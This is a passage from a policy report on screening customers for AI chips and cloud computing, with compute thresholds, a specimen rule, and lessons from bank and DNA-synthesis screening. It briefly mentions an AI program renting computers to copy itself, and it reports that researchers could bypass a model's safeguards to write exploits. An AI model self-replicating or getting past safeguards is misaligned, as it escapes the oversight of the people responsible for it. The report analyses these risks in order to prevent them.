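A G7 body makes more sense if governments mainly want to stop criminals and terrorists, and if the United States is willing to start the work in 2027. The G7 would have to invite Taiwan, South Korea and several host countries from the start. It could add China later, as FATF did in 2007, but only if the first rules did not target Chinese companies. The certification plan requires more of governments, which would first have to agree on minimum standards and then give up some trade to enforce them.

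The US–China channel becomes the most useful forum if both governments start to fear the same customers, perhaps after a serious attack launched from rented computers. Their first agreement could be short, requiring cloud providers to verify who opens an account, keep the records and answer urgent requests from the other side. Each government would still decide for itself which foreign companies to refuse.

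## Writing the common rule: who screens whom, and above what size

The governments that write a common rule will have to decide which companies do the screening, which customers they screen, what counts as proof, when to turn a customer away, and above what size the full checks begin. Most of these choices depend on what companies can find out about their customers. If a rule requires information that nobody collects, companies will either ignore it or shut out everyone, as happened with a US order in June 2026.

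### Who must screen

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan argued that chip rentals are easier to control than chip sales, partly because a cloud provider can recheck a customer's identity at any time.

This is a good argument for giving compute providers the main duty. But sellers need duties too, because some customers buy chips and run them themselves. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Checks on cloud customers do little to stop restricted chips from being shipped there.

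Resellers are the hardest link in the supply chain to check from upstream. According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A chip maker cannot investigate every firm down the chain, but it can refuse to supply a reseller that won't name its buyers.

In a data centre, one company may own the building and supply the power while another owns the chips and rents them out, and the duty to screen could fall on either. The landlord knows who pays for the floor space but may never learn who uses the machines. Under the November 2026 US rule, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. That wording makes the duty hard to escape, but each company may assume that another has done the checking. A common rule would work better if it made the company that gives the user an account responsible for screening, and required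 the landlord to identify only its tenant.

Some AI developers use their own chips, and Heim and colleagues argue that they should not be able to avoid oversight by treating this computing as an internal matter. Whether this is important depends on the aim. If governments want to know about very large training runs, exempting in-house computing would leave out many of the largest. If they want to keep chips from a rival state, it makes little sense for Google to verify its own identity, and a record of usage would be enough.

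### Which customers

A rule could cover only foreign customers, as the US proposal of 2024 mostly did. This would save less money than it seems to, since a provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign. It would also work badly as an international standard. If every country screened only foreigners, Orrin Systems, the invented company that failed an American server maker's checks, could rent chips at home without being screened. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the American checks to domestic customers because dangerous AI development could also happen in the United States.

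Full checks on every customer would be the most thorough option and by far the most expensive. A provider would have to trace the owners of every small software company that rents a single chip for an afternoon. The costs can grow large, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime.

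A size threshold keeps the number of full checks low. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far above or far below a high threshold, because training a leading model takes much more computing than ordinary AI work. Customers above the threshold usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about them and has time to ask for documents. But small customers, who would not get a full check, can still be dangerous.

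The graded system that Egan and Heim suggested, with light checks for everyone and full checks for the largest users, is therefore the best of these options. But most cloud customers store files or run websites and never use an advanced AI chip, so the light checks should apply only to those who do.

Egan and Heim mention that an AI program might try to rent computers for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. Even a light check by the provider that each account belongs to a real person or registered company would make this harder.

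### What compute providers already know

The drafters do not have to start from nothing. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They set out which information providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP address, language | Yes | Much of it, yes |
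| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Data on the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Data on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | Not applicable, since providers normally can't look |

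Providers have much better evidence of how much computing a customer uses than of who the customer is. A rule should therefore use billing data to decide when full checks begin, and require outside evidence, such as company register entries, to establish identity.

The middle rows can help show what a customer is doing. A large training run uses thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate for weeks, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which software used data on individual machines to tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers generally ran the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify.

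Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs that customers should have reported. If the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it flags 95 of those 100, but also 495 jobs that did not need reporting, so more than four in five alarms are false. A provider can use such software to choose which customers to question, but should not cut off a customer or report it to the government on that evidence alone.

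### What counts as proof

For a light check, a provider could verify the customer's legal name, company registration and means of payment. The full list that Egan and Heim proposed is much longer and includes the company's articles of association and board members, and each beneficial owner's aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. They think customers can easily produce most of this because their banks already require it.

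A determined customer can also produce convincing false documents. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest commissioning an intelligence report on the company and its owners, a practice borrowed from finance. That is reasonable for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, but not for a university lab's order.

The rule also has to say whether ownership means the people at the top of the chain or the company at the top. The two tests can give different answers:

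- A company in Singapore belongs to a large group with its headquarters in Beijing. The group's shares trade on a stock exchange and no shareholder has as much as 25%. A check for beneficial owners may find nobody except a senior manager. A check of the ultimate parent's headquarters finds Beijing at once.
- Another company in Singapore has no parent. One investor, who lives in Beijing, owns 60% of it directly. The headquarters test finds only Singapore, while the beneficial ownership test finds the investor.

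American export law uses the headquarters test, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The test covers a new subsidiary from its first day, even if officials don't yet know it exists. But it also catches many harmless businesses, and a company can avoid it by moving its headquarters. Heim and Egan preferred to restrict named companies, such as those on the Entity List, and to widen the restrictions only if AI models proved dangerous enough. They worried that broad restrictions would drive customers to providers elsewhere.

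A common standard could leave this argument open by requiring providers to record both the beneficial owners and the ultimate parent, and letting each government decide what to do about them. Providers in a country that rejects the American test would still collect the facts they need to comply with it. Recording both would add little work, since tracing the owners usually involves identifying the parent.

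### Which warning signs require more questions

Egan and Heim list unexplained funding, internet connections from a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from one among the signs of a high-risk customer.

These signs differ greatly in strength. A customer's inability to say where $40 million came from is strong evidence, because few honest businesses have that problem. An internet address is much weaker evidence, because an honest employee may be travelling and a location is easy to disguise. Egan and Heim also include managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. That could cover many ordinary scientists, so it should prompt a question at most, and only in combination with another sign.

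The most useful sign may be a mismatch between a customer's declared use and its usage data, which Heim and colleagues suggest that providers compare. Suppose a customer says it will run a finished customer-service model. Its chips should be busier during the day than at night, and should exchange a lot of data with the internet. If they instead run at a constant rate for six weeks with almost no outside traffic, the provider should ask why. The customer may have an innocent explanation, and may be able to give it without showing its code.

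A rule that only requires "rigorous" procedures would let each provider decide what to check. The conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, use that word for the checks a buyer must make on remote users. One provider might ask for ownership papers while another accepts a valid credit card. A short list of warning signs that providers must always ask customers about would set a minimum and still let providers ask more.

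### When to refuse, report or stop service

New customers are the easiest to refuse. A provider doesn't open an account for one that won't identify itself or is on a list of people it may not serve. An existing customer that grows is harder to refuse, because the provider already has a contract with it. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would end the customer's access if it had not finished the full checks by the time the customer reached the threshold. The earlier warnings are meant to make this rare.

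Providers should report a customer when they suspect a crime, as banks do, because they can't investigate it themselves and shouldn't wait until they are certain. But if they had to report every software alert, most reports to the government office would be false alarms. It makes sense to question the customer first, then report if the customer doesn't answer or the answer is implausible. If a customer appears to be planning an attack, the provider should report without asking, since a question might warn them.

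Stopping service can do damage because the customer may be running a hospital's software on the same account. Heim and colleagues describe milder measures, such as reducing the customer's computing power or turning off only the suspicious job. Closing an account is technically simple, but providers cannot currently block one AI model across all their machines without looking at customers' code or data.

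The rule should also cover companies that discover an old mistake. When the Bureau of Industry and Security gave data-centre operators their reprieve in May 2026, it also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A similar procedure in a common rule would give providers a reason to check their old accounts. Without one, a provider that found a forbidden customer might say nothing.

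### The threshold in chips and in training computation

The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. Nvidia advertises about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training for Rubin, the generation it launched in January 2026, which gives a TPP of 140,000.

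| Chip | Approximate TPP | Smallest order above 12 million TPP | TPP of 760 such chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 12 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 27 million |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 106 million |

The last column shows why the limit should be set in TPP rather than in number of chips. If the limit had been 760 chips, a customer using the newest ones could have rented almost nine times as much computing power without a licence. With a limit in TPP, the number of chips a customer can rent without a licence halves each time the power of each chip doubles.

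To see what 12 million TPP can do, convert it into training computation. Dividing by 8 gives 1.5 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips could do at most 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. Real training runs waste time waiting for data and for other chips. If they achieve 40% of the theoretical speed, the result is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a month. (An H100 using 16-bit numbers would do half as many.)

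Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by a common estimate. A customer at the limit would need 13 months to perform that many. The same customer would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a training run.

The two thresholds are so far apart because they have different purposes. The executive order was meant to reveal the largest training runs in the world. The November rule is meant to limit the computing power available to certain companies, including for running models and for smaller projects. A common standard that used the higher threshold would be useless for limiting those companies, but if it required a report on every customer above the lower one, governments would receive a great many reports about ordinary businesses.

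Researchers also keep finding ways, through better software, to train an equally good model with less computation, so 12 million TPP will be enough to train a more capable model next year than it is now. Egan and Heim want governments to review the threshold regularly, and they point out that it could be raised as well as lowered, if society became better at handling the risks. Reviewing it on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, would help companies plan.

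### What happens when a customer divides its order

To do 10²⁶ operations in six months while staying below 12 million TPP at every provider, Orrin would need 11 independent providers. It would need 22 if governments halved the limit, and 129 if they lowered it to one million TPP, which would be very hard to arrange secretly. But 64 H100s, or eight ordinary servers, are enough to reach one million TPP, so thousands of start-ups and university groups might have to go through the full checks.

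Chips in 11 unconnected data centres are poorly suited to one large training run, but they work well for running finished models, generating training data or testing many small ideas. Heim and Egan warn that a country could send these tasks abroad and keep its own chips free for training.

One proposal is for cloud companies to report to the government every six months how much computing they have contracted to each region, including to customers below the threshold. If 11 providers each gained a customer just under the threshold, the regional total would rise even though no single account looked suspicious. The government would see the increase but could not tell who was responsible unless providers compared their customer lists, which raises problems of privacy and competition law.

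A customer can also divide its order over time. The November limit applies to the computing power available at once, so a customer can stay just below it for years. A limit on total computation would eventually catch this customer, but not one who changed providers every few months, unless the providers shared their records.

### Chips, computation or money

Governments could base the threshold on the number or power of the chips, the computation a customer has used, or the amount the customer has spent.

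| Basis | When the provider knows | What better chips do to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | When the customer signs | Loosen it | Quickly out of date |
| Chip power, in TPP | When the customer signs | Little; fewer chips reach the limit | Misses customers who stay small for a long time |
| Computation used | As the bill grows | Little; the customer reaches the limit sooner | May trigger too late for a very large customer |
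| Money spent | When the customer pays | Usually loosen it | Depends on prices, discounts and currencies |

Spending is the most familiar measure, and any billing department could apply it. It is a useful warning sign but a poor threshold, because the amount of computing a given sum buys can change. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $1.4 million a month. If the price fell by half, the same sum would rent 1,520. A provider could also lower a favoured customer's recorded spending by giving it a discount or accepting shares in the company instead of cash.

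For governments worried about powerful models, the most relevant measure is the computation a customer has used, but it may give too little warning. A customer with 100,000 H100s, working at 40% of their 8-bit speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. A warning at half the threshold would come after about a week, leaving hardly enough time to trace the owners of a complicated group of companies. The provider knows a customer's chip power before the first job starts, but a limit on chip power alone would miss customers who build up a large total slowly. Starting the full checks when a customer reaches either limit would cover both cases at little extra cost.

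The rule also has to say how to count computation. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical count, which multiplies the chips' full speed by the hours rented, from an empirical count, which is based on how busy the chips were. At 40% efficiency, the theoretical count is two and a half times the empirical one. But a provider can calculate it from the bill alone, and a customer can't lower it by disguising its work. A provider could use the theoretical count by default and accept measured data from a customer that wants to show it did less.

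An account's total computing use can also exceed what was used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because of experiments. The theoretical count is therefore a good reason to question a customer, but weak evidence that the customer has trained a model above some limit.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

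In June 2026, an American order required a company to separate its customers by a fact it had never recorded. The order concerned access to AI models rather than chips, but a cloud provider could easily face the same problem.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

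Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

Anthropic's difficulty came from the limits of what cloud providers know about their customers, as the table shows. A billing address doesn't establish nationality, so a provider can mistake a French engineer working in Texas for an American, or an American on holiday in France for a foreigner. When the account belongs to a company, the provider may not know its users' names. To obey the order exactly, Anthropic would have had to collect and verify the citizenship of every user, and its business customers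 would have had to do the same for their staff.

In its second letter, the government switched to a list of approved organisations, which a provider can check by recognising the customer, without learning each employee's nationality. The November rule on chips is also easier to apply than the June order, because it depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered. The rule gives data centres with existing customers 90 days to get a licence.

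A common rule should restrict customers only on the basis of facts that providers have had time to collect. If a government adds a new category, such as companies controlled by a particular state, providers need time to ask existing customers about it. In an emergency, the government can instead name the customers it wants cut off. An immediate order against a broad category forces providers to choose between breaking the rule and shutting out many customers who have done nothing wrong.

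### A specimen rule

The text below combines these choices. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and the light checks apply only to customers who buy or use advanced AI chips.

1. A company that sells advanced AI chips, or rents out access to them, must screen its direct customer. The company that gives a user an account must keep screening while the account is open. A company that uses its own chips must keep usage records.
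2. For every customer, domestic or foreign, the company verifies the legal name, registration and means of payment. It records the ultimate parent and headquarters that the customer declares, and checks all these names against the national list of customers it must refuse.
3. Full checks are due before a customer rents more than 12 million TPP at once, buys more than that in 12 months, or uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 12 months. Providers count operations as full 8-bit speed multiplied by hours rented. Accounts under common control count as one.
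4. In a full check, the company verifies the directors, the beneficial owners, the ultimate parent and the source of funds from independent records. The customer states its purpose in writing.
5. The provider starts the full check when a customer has used half of the computation limit, and reminds the customer at 80%.
6. The company must ask questions if usage does not fit the stated purpose, funding is unclear, or separate accounts share owners, directors or payment details. An individual's nationality is not a warning sign by itself.
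7. The company refuses listed customers and those who fail a check. It reports an unexplained suspicion to the national office within five working days, without telling the customer. It stops service at once if ordered to or if there is an immediate danger, and otherwise gives 14 days' notice.
8. A customer that resells chips or access applies this rule to its own clients, and names to its supplier any client above a limit.
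9. Companies keep records for five years after the relationship ends and may report their own past mistakes for a reduced penalty.
10. Governments give 90 days' notice of any new category of restricted customer. They may restrict a named customer immediately.

The simplest case is a university that rents 400 H100s for a year to study proteins. The chips total 6.3 million TPP, so a light check is enough at the start. The provider begins the full check after 146 days, when the university has used half of the computation limit, and completes it long before the university would pass the limit on day 293. Nobody owns a public university, so the provider records the senior official responsible and confirms the funding with the research council that paid for it. The provider does not ask for the students' nationalities. But if a professor lets a private company use the chips, the university has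 become a reseller and must screen that company.

The second customer is a start-up in Singapore that wants 1,000 B200s from a provider in Japan. This is 36 million TPP, so the provider runs the full check first. It shows that a group headquartered in Beijing owns 70% of the start-up. The specimen rule does not require the provider to refuse, and Japanese law may not either. American law requires a licence, and it applies to the provider because the chips are American. Without the full check, the provider might have broken that law by mistake.

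If the start-up then asks for only 300 B200s, the order comes to 10.8 million TPP, which is below both the American limit and the first limit in the specimen rule. The start-up still has to declare its parent, and the provider starts the full check after about 86 days of constant use. The start-up could place similar orders with ten other providers, and none of them would notice the other orders from its own records.

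The third customer, a reseller, rents 5,000 H100s from a large cloud company and rents them out to 60 clients. The cloud company does a full check on the reseller and finds that its owners are respectable. Two of the reseller's clients rent 500 chips each, below the limit. But they have the same director and pay from the same bank account, so the reseller has to count them as one customer with 15.8 million TPP. It does the full check, discovers that both belong to Orrin, and has to give the name to the cloud company. If Orrin is on the national list, the reseller must refuse it.

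An honest reseller would catch Orrin this way, but a dishonest one could report two unrelated clients, and the cloud company would see only that the reseller was using 5,000 chips. The cloud company could ask for the client files if its contract gave it that right, but it would also need a reason to check.

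## Rules agreed among firms

Companies can agree on screening rules without waiting for governments. For example, a cloud company's contracts can give it the right to see a reseller's client files, and competing companies can agree to ask every customer for the same documents. Large banks agreed on common rules for screening wealthy clients in 2000, and companies that make DNA to order agreed on their own screening rules in 2009. In both industries, a few firms with much of the market wrote the first common text, and public bodies later drew on it or issued their own rules. Neither group regularly tested whether its members followed the rules.

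### Why eleven banks wrote the Wolfsberg Principles

By the late 1990s, countries had put FATF's early Recommendations into law in different ways. Pieth and Aiolfi explain in *The Wolfsberg Process* that an international bank managing rich people's money, a business called private banking, had to follow all these laws at once and could still lose clients to a competitor in a country with looser ones. The banks waited for regulators to harmonise the rules, but FATF was busy with offshore centres.

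Scandals then emerged at banks in Switzerland, Britain, Luxembourg and the United States, which had handled money for Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler, and his family. US banks had also had serious trouble with important Russian clients.

Outsiders made the first move. They included the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who chaired an OECD working group on bribery. Aiolfi and Bauer (2012), in *The Wolfsberg Group*, describe hesitant early meetings, because the banks were competitors and used to leaving standards to regulators. The breakthrough came when they agreed to show one another their internal rules for checking clients. Their specialists then met at Château Wolfsberg in Switzerland to draft a common text. (Both accounts come from people close to the group, so they may be generous to it.)

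Eleven banks announced anti-money laundering principles for private banking on 30 October 2000 (Swissinfo, *Leading banks establish anti-money laundering principles*, 2000). The 2012 revision, the Wolfsberg Group's *Private Banking Principles*, requires a bank to identify the beneficial owners of every account and find out how they became rich. The bank also records how large and active it expects the account to be, so that it can notice a change.

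Someone other than the private banker who brought in the client must normally approve the account, and senior managers must approve accounts for politicians and other prominent officials. Chip sellers could easily adopt similar rules. A salesperson who earns a commission on a large order should not be the only one to judge the buyer.

Little of this was new in 2000, but the banks promised to apply it in all their branches and subsidiaries, including those in offshore centres. A client whom a bank refused in Zurich could no longer expect weaker checks at its Caribbean office. Pieth and Aiolfi assume that the members had more than 60% of the world private banking market and perhaps half of the market in each important offshore centre. A cloud company could make the same promise about its data centres, so that a customer in Malaysia would face the same checks as one in Virginia.

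A Swiss campaign group pointed out at the time that the principles included no penalties. A lawyer quoted by WealthBriefingAsia called them "rather weak" and thought the banks were trying to please the American authorities. Pieth and Aiolfi accept that the banks' group could not enforce the principles, but argue that bank supervisors monitored its members indirectly.

That monitoring did not prevent serious failures. In 2012 HSBC, a founding member of the group, agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion after admitting that it had failed to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Among other failures, its American arm barely monitored transfers from its Mexican arm in the late 2000s, although the group had published principles on dealings between banks in 2002.

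The group had more success influencing public rules. FATF invited it to help lead a working group on the risk-based approach, which later became part of the 40 Recommendations. The banks had a commercial reason to want this approach because it let them spend less on checking ordinary clients. Chip and cloud companies that wrote a standard early would probably also shape later laws to suit themselves.

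### A shared questionnaire for checking other banks

A correspondent bank must rely on other banks to check customers it never meets. For years, each correspondent used its own form to ask about those checks. The Bank for International Settlements reported in *BCBS, CPMI, FATF and FSB welcome industry initiative facilitating correspondent banking* (2018) that about 7,000 banks had more than a million correspondent relationships and no standard format for the information.

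The Wolfsberg Group released a common questionnaire in October 2017, based on its members' own forms. It covers a bank's ownership, its services and its controls against money laundering, terrorist financing, corruption and sanctions breaches. Sayre (2018) counted 110 questions, up from 28 in the group's 2014 version. The group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* says two senior people must sign the answers, and recommends that the bank review them every 12 to 18 months.

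FATF and three other international bodies welcomed the questionnaire in March 2018. They were worried that correspondent banks were closing the accounts of banks in some countries, partly because the checks cost more than the accounts earned. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board noted that large banks had committed to using the questionnaire by the end of 2019 (FSB 2018). The Wolfsberg Group, which wrote it, still has only 12 member banks, according to its *About us* page.

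The common questionnaire is probably the part of the Wolfsberg model that would transfer best to computing. A server maker that sells to a data-centre operator depends on the operator's checks of its own customers, much as a bank depends on the checks made by another bank it serves. A common form could ask who owns the operator, whether it identifies its customers' ultimate parents, which customers rent more than 12 million TPP and what it requires of resellers. The operator could give the same signed answers to every supplier.

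A dishonest operator could still lie on the form. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, accepts an industry questionnaire only as a starting point for assessing risk. But a false written answer is useful evidence, as in Singapore's 2025 case over Nvidia servers.

### How DNA companies screen orders and customers

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which make and mail it. A customer could order genetic material from a dangerous virus, so the companies check both the order and the customer.

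Five companies agreed on a common protocol in 2009 and founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They estimated in the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Under the protocol, summarised in Bionity's article of the same title, members compare every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and screen the customer. They keep records for eight years, and may refuse an order and report it to the authorities.

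The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards.

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered DNA of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and 36 had shipped it. The 36 included members of the consortium, so membership did not guarantee that a company would catch a worrying order. The providers were not breaking American law, which did not require them to screen orders.

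This result is discouraging for compute providers because DNA companies have an easier job in one respect. They can read the whole order before they fill it, while a compute provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data. But compute providers have longer to notice a mistake, since they can cut off a customer months after the sale.

### Government guidance and the ISO standard for DNA

Public guidance followed the industry's protocol by about a year. The U.S. Government's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) recommended checks on customers and orders but left them voluntary. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its advice to people who use DNA or pass it on. In a companion guide, HHS asks companies to keep records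 for at least three years, and mentions eight years as an option if the burden is not too great. The three-year minimum is shorter than the period the consortium's members had promised 14 years earlier.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, offers a more formal route. Its standard ISO 20688-2 (ISO, 2024) sets requirements for making synthetic DNA. Most concern quality, but one section covers safety and security. In *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation on the work of the international biosecurity organisation IBBIS, Peresson (2025) says the standard describes the expected screening only in outline. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have weak checks.

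In June 2026 ISO (2026) registered a proposal for a further standard to fill in these details. It would cover checks on customers and their intended use, reporting, record-keeping, intermediaries, and orders that a customer splits among several suppliers. All of these have counterparts in computing. ISO standards often take about three years to write, and this one is at the earliest stage.

ISO could be a useful forum for a standard on verifying cloud customers. Its members include the United States, China, Malaysia and Singapore, though not Taiwan. The standard could set out how to trace a customer's ultimate parent company without listing which parents are unacceptable. ISO would be a poor forum for deciding whom to refuse, for the same reason that Wassenaar is.

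### What chip and cloud companies have promised

Chip makers, server makers and cloud providers do not appear to have agreed on a common screening protocol. Individual companies have published proposals, contract terms and voluntary measures, and many of these place no duty on the company itself.

Microsoft's paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, mainly called for legislation. It proposed that governments license the data centres that run the most capable models, and that the company dealing directly with a customer know who that customer is. Two months later, seven American AI companies made safety commitments at the White House, but these did not include checks on customers for computing power. Egan and Heim point out that the commitments were unenforceable and unlikely to change what other companies did.

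Contract terms are binding, but mostly on the customer. In Amazon's standard cloud agreement, customers promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a sanctions list. Dell's terms of sale forbid buyers from passing its products to prohibited users or countries. These terms give the seller a good reason to end the contract if the customer has lied, but they do not oblige the seller to check whether the customer is telling the truth.

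AI developers have gone further in restricting access to their models. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some business customers for a government identity document before they could use its most advanced models. That September Anthropic added its own ownership test to its terms, excluding companies more than 50% owned by firms from places it does not serve, including China.

It was not easy to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities. Compute providers have fewer customers to check, and those customers usually spend far more, but the providers would face the same kind of deception.

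Nvidia has published more about where its customers are than about how it checks them. In its 2025 financial year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, while less than 2% came from shipments to Singapore. Nvidia explained that companies use Singapore to centralise their invoices. This can be innocent, but it means a seller must look beyond the billing address. In December 2025 Nvidia also announced software that can help data-centre operators see where their chips are, but installing it is voluntary, so a smuggler can leave it out.

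Firms make firmer commitments when a government is involved. Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, made a binding agreement on security and compliance in 2024 after consulting the American and Emirati governments. They have not published the full text, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly G42 must check its customers. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is clearer because it makes screening remote users a condition of the export licence.

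### Large orders and sellers outside the group

A private agreement works best when most of the market takes part and no member gains much by cheating. The computing market meets the first condition fairly well, because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power and could agree on a protocol among themselves. Nvidia could then make the protocol a condition of supply for many other companies.

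A customer refused by every firm in a screening protocol can still buy from firms outside it, even if those firms make up a fairly small part of the market. This can defeat the screening of DNA orders, because one small parcel from one careless company may be all the customer needs. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, however, so a protocol that covered most of the market would at least make the search for suppliers longer and more expensive.

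Firms are much more tempted to cheat in computing than in gene synthesis. A gene order may be worth a few hundred dollars, so the seller loses almost nothing by refusing it. Suppose Orrin Systems, the invented company that failed an American server maker's checks, offers to buy 4,000 H200s for $120 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each. A manager under pressure to meet a sales target will be tempted to accept a weak explanation of who owns Orrin, especially if a competitor seems ready to do so.

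A shared fear of scandal gave the banks a reason to resist such temptations. Chip sellers have less to fear from bad publicity, because few people know which company sold a server. They do fear prosecution and losing their export rights, but these threats come from the law. A private standard on computing is therefore more likely to hold alongside a legal duty than to replace one.

The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" but appears to leave companies to work out much of the detail. This gives them a good opportunity to agree on which documents would satisfy the requirement and send the agreed text to the Bureau of Industry and Security before comments close on 19 January 2027.

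### The cost to smaller providers

Strict rules can also help large firms by burdening their smaller competitors. A screening team that costs $2 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a provider that earns $40 million, but 0.005% at one that earns $40 billion. The larger provider would need a bigger team, but the cost would still be a smaller share of its revenue.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, among the challenges for DNA policy. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, finds this concern largely unpersuasive. It argues that the DNA market is competitive and fragmented, that cheap screening tools exist, and that governments can adapt the requirements to different kinds of business.

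The point about fragmentation does not apply to computing, where five companies own most of the capacity and would have the most influence over a private standard. The other two points could still help. Small providers could share a screening service instead of each hiring investigators, and light checks for small customers would limit the number of expensive cases. Smaller providers should also have seats in the drafting group, or they may reasonably suspect that it is meant to get rid of them.

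### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements among rivals. The main US statute is the Sherman Act, and the EU's founding treaties contain a similar ban. Whether a screening standard is legal depends on what the companies agree to do.

If rival providers agree to ask for the same ownership documents, the agreement is fairly easy to defend under competition law, because each provider can still decide for itself whether to serve the customer. If they agree that none of them will serve a particular customer, they may be organising a boycott, unless the law already requires each of them to refuse. Exchanging customers' names carries a level of risk between these two, and the risk rises if the providers also reveal prices, spare capacity or planned orders.

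The Wolfsberg banks dealt with these concerns partly by having independent outsiders at their meetings. Aiolfi and Bauer think this can be a satisfactory solution if the group settles its working methods at the start. Having outsiders present may not be enough for chip companies, because Nvidia is so dominant that a promise to supply only members of a private group could shut competitors out of the market.

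Companies that sell in China also have to consider Chinese law. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law in connection with an earlier acquisition. The regulator could also investigate an agreement to refuse Chinese customers.

Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how compute providers can share information without breaking antitrust law. Guidance would protect cautious companies from American regulators, but not foreign ones. A legal duty to refuse particular customers would protect them better, because a company that obeys it is not joining a private boycott.

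### Turning a private standard into law

Governments can give a private standard legal force through procurement or licences, or by naming it in a statute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes procurement as an incentive that governments can use alongside mandatory rules.

The United States used procurement to promote DNA screening. Under its 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA from providers that attested to screening orders and customers, keeping records, reporting suspicious orders and protecting their data (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Providers could post the attestation on a public website or give it to the customer and the funding agency. Privately funded buyers can still use providers that have made no such attestation. A newer US policy has the same gap, according to NTI's *New U.S.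 DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which calls on Congress to close it.

Procurement can still influence foreign companies, because they want American customers. Hopkins suggests that US market-access requirements could spread DNA screening around the world without a diplomatic agreement. For computing, the US government could buy cloud services only from providers that apply a common standard to all their customers. This would easily reach Amazon and Microsoft, but not a Malaysian provider that never sells to the US government.

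Licence conditions would apply to that provider as long as it needed new American chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Officials could make compliance with a published industry standard a condition of such licences. Buyers would then know the requirements in advance, and every licence could contain the same checks.

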